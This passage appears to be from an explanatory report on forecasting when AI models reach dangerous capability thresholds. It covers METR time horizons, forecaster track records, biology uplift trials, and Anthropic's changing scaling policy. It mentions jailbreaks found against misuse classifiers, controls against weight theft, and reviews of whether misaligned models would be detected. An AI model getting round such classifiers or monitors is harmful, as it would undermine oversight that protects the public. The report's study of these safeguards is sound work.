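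Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI has this problem, because no scale exists on which one more unit always means the same improvement.

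METR's time horizons also apply mainly to software. They are similar for maths but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, so they can't be used to predict when AI will reach a threshold in biology. METR's November update added work that requires judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

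### How well people have predicted AI progress

Forecasters can allow for changes that a fitted curve would miss, but their early record was poor. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was 50%. They also underestimated the best score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by about ten points. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in July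 2025.

These results fit Yudkowsky's claim that experts miss imminent advances, but later forecasters sometimes expected too much progress. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a survey of forecasts for 2025. Scores on a hacking benchmark rose faster than the combined forecast, but three of the best-informed participants made their worst errors by overestimating progress in software engineering or AI research. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours.

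In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a forecast that can be checked against METR's November figure. She expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which could solve 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March, Cotra raised her estimate to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

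The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median. Reaching 100 hours would take nearly two more doublings, or about seven months at the current rate, so her March revision looks much too high. But METR had changed its tasks, and the same models might have reached a longer horizon on the kind of tasks she had in mind. The old tasks couldn't settle the question because models could already do nearly all of them, as she had warned. The estimate that prompted her revision was also very imprecise, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her original method of extending the long-run trend and adding something for a possible speed-up seems to have worked better than reacting to one new result.

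### Two forecasts about biology

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute come closest to testing whether anyone can forecast a capability threshold. The first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained each of 13 capabilities.

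One of these capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could do this. This estimate works much like a capability threshold, since the experts linked a specific test result to a fivefold increase in risk before they knew that any model had achieved it.

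Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute thought models had probably also passed a second threshold, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. A company that scheduled its mitigations by these forecasts would have been at least five years late.

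The experts thought that protections could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the annual risk at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Such legislation takes years, and the forecasts seemed to allow enough time for it.

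The second study collected forecasts of how much AI models would help people in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a trial with 153 novices in mid-2025, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The novices had eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Active Site gave them materials but few instructions, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three tasks. They reported the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

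| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected too much of AI. The median forecast was that AI would more than double the success rate, but four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant. Four successes in 77 are consistent with a true success rate of about 1% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was too high, but AI may still provide a modest benefit.

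Part of the error had nothing to do with AI, because the forecasters also overestimated how well novices with only the internet would do. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors, possibly because skilled people forget how hard a routine procedure is for a beginner. But 17 virologists are too few to be sure that they forecast worse than the others.

In these two studies, forecasters expected high test scores too late and practical help too early. If that pattern is general, models will reach a threshold based on written tests earlier than forecasters expect, but some time will remain before the danger is real, which would serve as a safety buffer. The trial can't show how long that gap lasts, because it tested models from summer 2025, only months after o3 matched the virologists. After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active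 Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These small increases may be too small, given that forecasters in the first study underestimated how soon models would score highly. The forecasters also said that a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without would roughly double their estimate of the risk of an outbreak.

Test scores also overstate how well models do office work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80%-success time horizons inferred from that index with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on research tasks. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.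 Forecasts of what a model can do in practice need data like this, which outsiders seldom have.

### How often technologies jump

Forecasts that extend a trend will fail if the technology suddenly jumps ahead of it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020, examined 38 historical trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, to find out how often this happens. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years early it came relative to the previous trend. Suppose a measure is at 600 and grows by two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the record is 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

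Ten events produced large, robust jumps, which appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. These are some of them.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
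| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

The researchers examined two AI trends, and neither jumped by even ten years' worth of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet made a famous advance in 2012, though the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

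The 32% figure is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It called the result a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, judged that 12 of 50 technologies had shown big discontinuities. Its author guessed that perhaps a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter definition, which would make the rate 8%.

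These jumps, though, are far larger than the ones that matter for if-then commitments. At seven months per doubling, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by more than 100,000. A one-year jump would only triple it, but could use up the whole warning margin. AI Impacts would not have counted a jump that small, or the speed-up that came with reasoning models. The low rate of century-sized jumps is therefore some evidence against the most extreme scenarios, but it is little help in predicting whether a company will get a year's notice.

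The causes of the jumps may be more useful than their frequency. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range but couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped in 1919. The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern, and Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted its jump. A tester who tracks AI's ability at each step of making a weapon could get similar warning.

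Other jumps came from discoveries that no existing trend pointed to. Physicists thought their theory of superconductors ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected type of ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and by 1988 related materials did so at about 125 kelvin.

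## What happened when models approached company thresholds

Several AI models have come close enough to a capability threshold that their developers acted. Anthropic has the longest published record. Its early policies grouped protections into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which required training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 protections once it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

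### The first threshold

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 protections.

| Date | What Anthropic had | Time before the release of Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A description of the ASL-3 protections | 20 months |
| October 2024 | Teams building them | 7 months |
| February 2025 | Test results suggesting that the next model might need them | 3 months |

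The February results came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants in two trials had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In one trial, novices did somewhat better with a model than without, but every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic judged the model far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 to suffice, but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

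Opus 4 then did clearly better on tasks that imitate acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections as a precaution and kept testing. It had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but its policy also required ASL-3 for any model it could not show to be well below the threshold.

Three months is very little time to build such protections from scratch. Anthropic could activate them because it had started work before any test result required them. This is close to the early warning Karnofsky had in mind, in which a developer starts work based on an expectation that a later test confirms. The expectation did not need to include a date, because Anthropic was willing to start without one.

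It is less clear whether the protections were ready. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic expected the first version to be imperfect. The main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block those that would help with a weapon. At first they covered only biological weapons. Outside testers, whom Anthropic paid for each flaw they reported, found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic worked out how to fix them.

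Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. For example, if the weights filled a terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic called its version of this control preliminary.

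Eight days before the release, Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to stop, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that jailbreaks were a more likely route to weapons advice than theft, and that only a few employees could steal the weights. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that some staff had thought the goal was to stop even skilled colleagues with authorised access, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time they had. The warning therefore gave Anthropic enough time for the protections it settled on, but not for the stronger ones some staff had expected.

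The protections also needed upkeep. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a reading of the company's latest risk assessment on a personal website, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed, and then revised its assessment of the weapons risk for the worse.

### Tests that stopped settling the question

Anthropic had given up its sixfold safety buffer well before Opus 4. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that no available technique could predict one with confidence. Some tests had also left out chain-of-thought prompting, which Davidson and his co-authors had estimated could improve performance as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much as a result. Its new policy replaced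 the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect performance. It also doubled the interval between routine tests to six months, because quarterly deadlines had left too little time to improve the tests.

Those changes made it harder to know how far away a threshold was. By February 2026 it was also hard to know whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer use the results to argue that the risk was low. The results didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers exam questions may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory.

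Longer trials were supposed to resolve this. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous and complained that stronger models exist before such studies finish. For example, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the time the results of the trial with 153 novices appeared. A null result for an old model provides some reassurance about later models, but less with each generation.

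Karnofsky proposed limit evals, the hardest tests that someone could practically run, for models that pass easy tests. Waiting for results makes these evals much less useful as a trigger, because a company can't hold every model for most of a year while volunteers grow cells unless it is prepared to pause. In practice, Anthropic applied the protections whenever it could not rule out the danger. That works well if the protections are a small burden, as Anthropic says the ASL-3 ones were, but badly if they are a very large one, because uncertainty alone is enough to trigger them.

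The same difficulty appeared with AI research. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had met the same problem with Opus 4.5, and had promised to write a sabotage risk report for each later model that was clearly more capable. This was sensible because Anthropic would do much of the work that the threshold would have required without first having to settle whether a model had reached it.

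### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3. Anthropic no longer promises to stop training or releasing models if it can't reduce their risk to an acceptable level. Some of the old requirements, including security against state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the industry. The company still commits to its ASL-3 protections, and it now publishes a list of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

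The change also removed the threshold that Anthropic had just found hard to rule out. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that a single, much higher threshold replaced the two for AI research. A model would meet the new threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment once a model reached AI R&D-4. The new policy drops that requirement, though the Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

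One reason Anthropic gave was that it was unsure whether models had reached a threshold. It had hoped that a model reaching one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this uncertainty made its argument weak.

The other reasons would apply even if the tests were perfect. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace of AI development. Governments had shown little interest in forcing everyone to stop. One company also could not provide the strongest protections alone. Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

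Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, describes it mainly as a way to fix design flaws in the old policy, including the implied commitment to pause alone. He doesn't think responsible companies should slow down when others won't, and he says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal of these policies. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build protection against states in that time without a pause, possibly of several years. An early forecast was supposed to give companies enough time to build such protection, but Anthropic's forecast left too little.

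He also says the commitment made him feel "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds, because declaring that a model had crossed one would have been very damaging to the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But such pressure would do the most harm when a test result is ambiguous.

His broadest conclusion is that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". The original plan assumed there would be a point early enough that companies had not yet imposed serious risk, but late enough that the evidence could win support for global action. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects AI companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". If he is right, a better forecast of when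 a model will enter the zone would help engineers prepare but do little to persuade anyone else.

### A sudden gain in hacking

The clearest test of a sudden gain came in April 2026, within weeks of the rewrite, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so much better at hacking than earlier models that the company offered it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

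Hacking was never a formal category in Anthropic's policy, as Williams and Freund point out. The old policy listed it only as a capability under "active assessment", and version 3 removed that listing without explanation. The four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still don't include it. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

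Anthropic tested the finished Mythos Preview, saw what it could do and chose not to release it widely, though no if-then commitment made it do so. Barnett and Thiergart had expected that developers could respond to misuse risk this way. But the test gave no advance warning for weight security, because the weights of a very capable hacking model already existed. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

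A seven-month jump is small compared with the century-sized jumps that AI Impacts counted, but large on the timescale of a company's planning. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the jump would use up three-quarters of a sixfold buffer. Forecasters had some reason to expect rapid progress in hacking, because computers can check the results, but they couldn't tell from that when the jump would come.

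OpenAI and Google DeepMind had formal thresholds for both hacking and biology. OpenAI warned in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. In July it applied the protections for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, though it had no definitive evidence that the model met that standard. It took the same kind of precaution for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels", which creates a safety buffer. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Google did not conclude that either model had reached the critical level.

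All three companies therefore acted before they had proof, when they had little more than suspicion to go on. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one trial by Anthropic, which tested whether people did better with help from the company's model and had only eight to ten participants per group. It listed none by OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### The thresholds in late 2026

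Anthropic has revised its AI research threshold twice since version 3. Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computing power together used to give a ninefold gain each year, they would now give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

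This threshold is easier to connect to danger than the skills of an entry-level researcher, but it gives poor early warning. Anthropic must compare the new rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and then decide how much of the change is due to automation. By the time the evidence is good, the acceleration has been under way for a while. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and may add others that are triggered earlier or are easier to measure.

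In May 2026 METR, an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's first Risk Report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. This fits METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, mostly because of AI.

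If METR is right, the warning came nearly four months after the event. Few people can check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers speed up their own work.

Anthropic already treats its recent models as needing protections against known biological weapons, so the open question is whether they could help create new ones. Since May 2026 the threshold has been a model that could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below that threshold. An ordinary uplift trial can't test this well because such specialists are so rare.

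### Outside criticism and the replies

Siméon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, objected in 2023 that company policies skip the first step of ordinary risk management. He argued that a company should first state the highest probability of a given harm it will accept, then work out which capabilities and protections would keep the risk below that level. A threshold such as "significantly help" a novice defines neither the probability nor the size of the harm. SaferAI later lowered its rating of Anthropic when the company's 2024 policy replaced specific requirements with more general ones.

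Anthropic replies, in effect, that nobody knows enough to write the specific version. In its record of changes to the policy, it argues that fixed methods go out of date and that predefined tests can miss new risks. The forecasts in biology support this, since experts who did put numbers on the danger expected a key test result at least five years later than it came. But Campos's approach would at least show what people disagree about. METR and Anthropic have argued over whether a risk was "low" or "very low", and without numbers it is hard to tell how far apart they are.

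Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more concerned about trust. He welcomes Anthropic's honesty but considers the change a broken promise, because its staff had told people the policy would bind the company. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, who thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should answer for publishing it. Hubinger, who had defended these policies as "pauses done right", now thinks people should put less weight on the theory behind them.

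Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how much political support there would be, and that the new commitments offer more transparency that outsiders can verify. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but later came to a similar view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. They still worry that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

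*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. The reviewers attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A safety argument based on limited capabilities holds only until those capabilities improve, so it needs a good forecast more than any other kind of safety argument does.

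In his November review of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz accepted that the model was below the higher biology threshold, but he didn't expect such tests to catch a step change in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its own case on misalignment, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic did catch the jump in Mythos Preview before a general release, but only after training the model, which may be too late if a model is misaligned.
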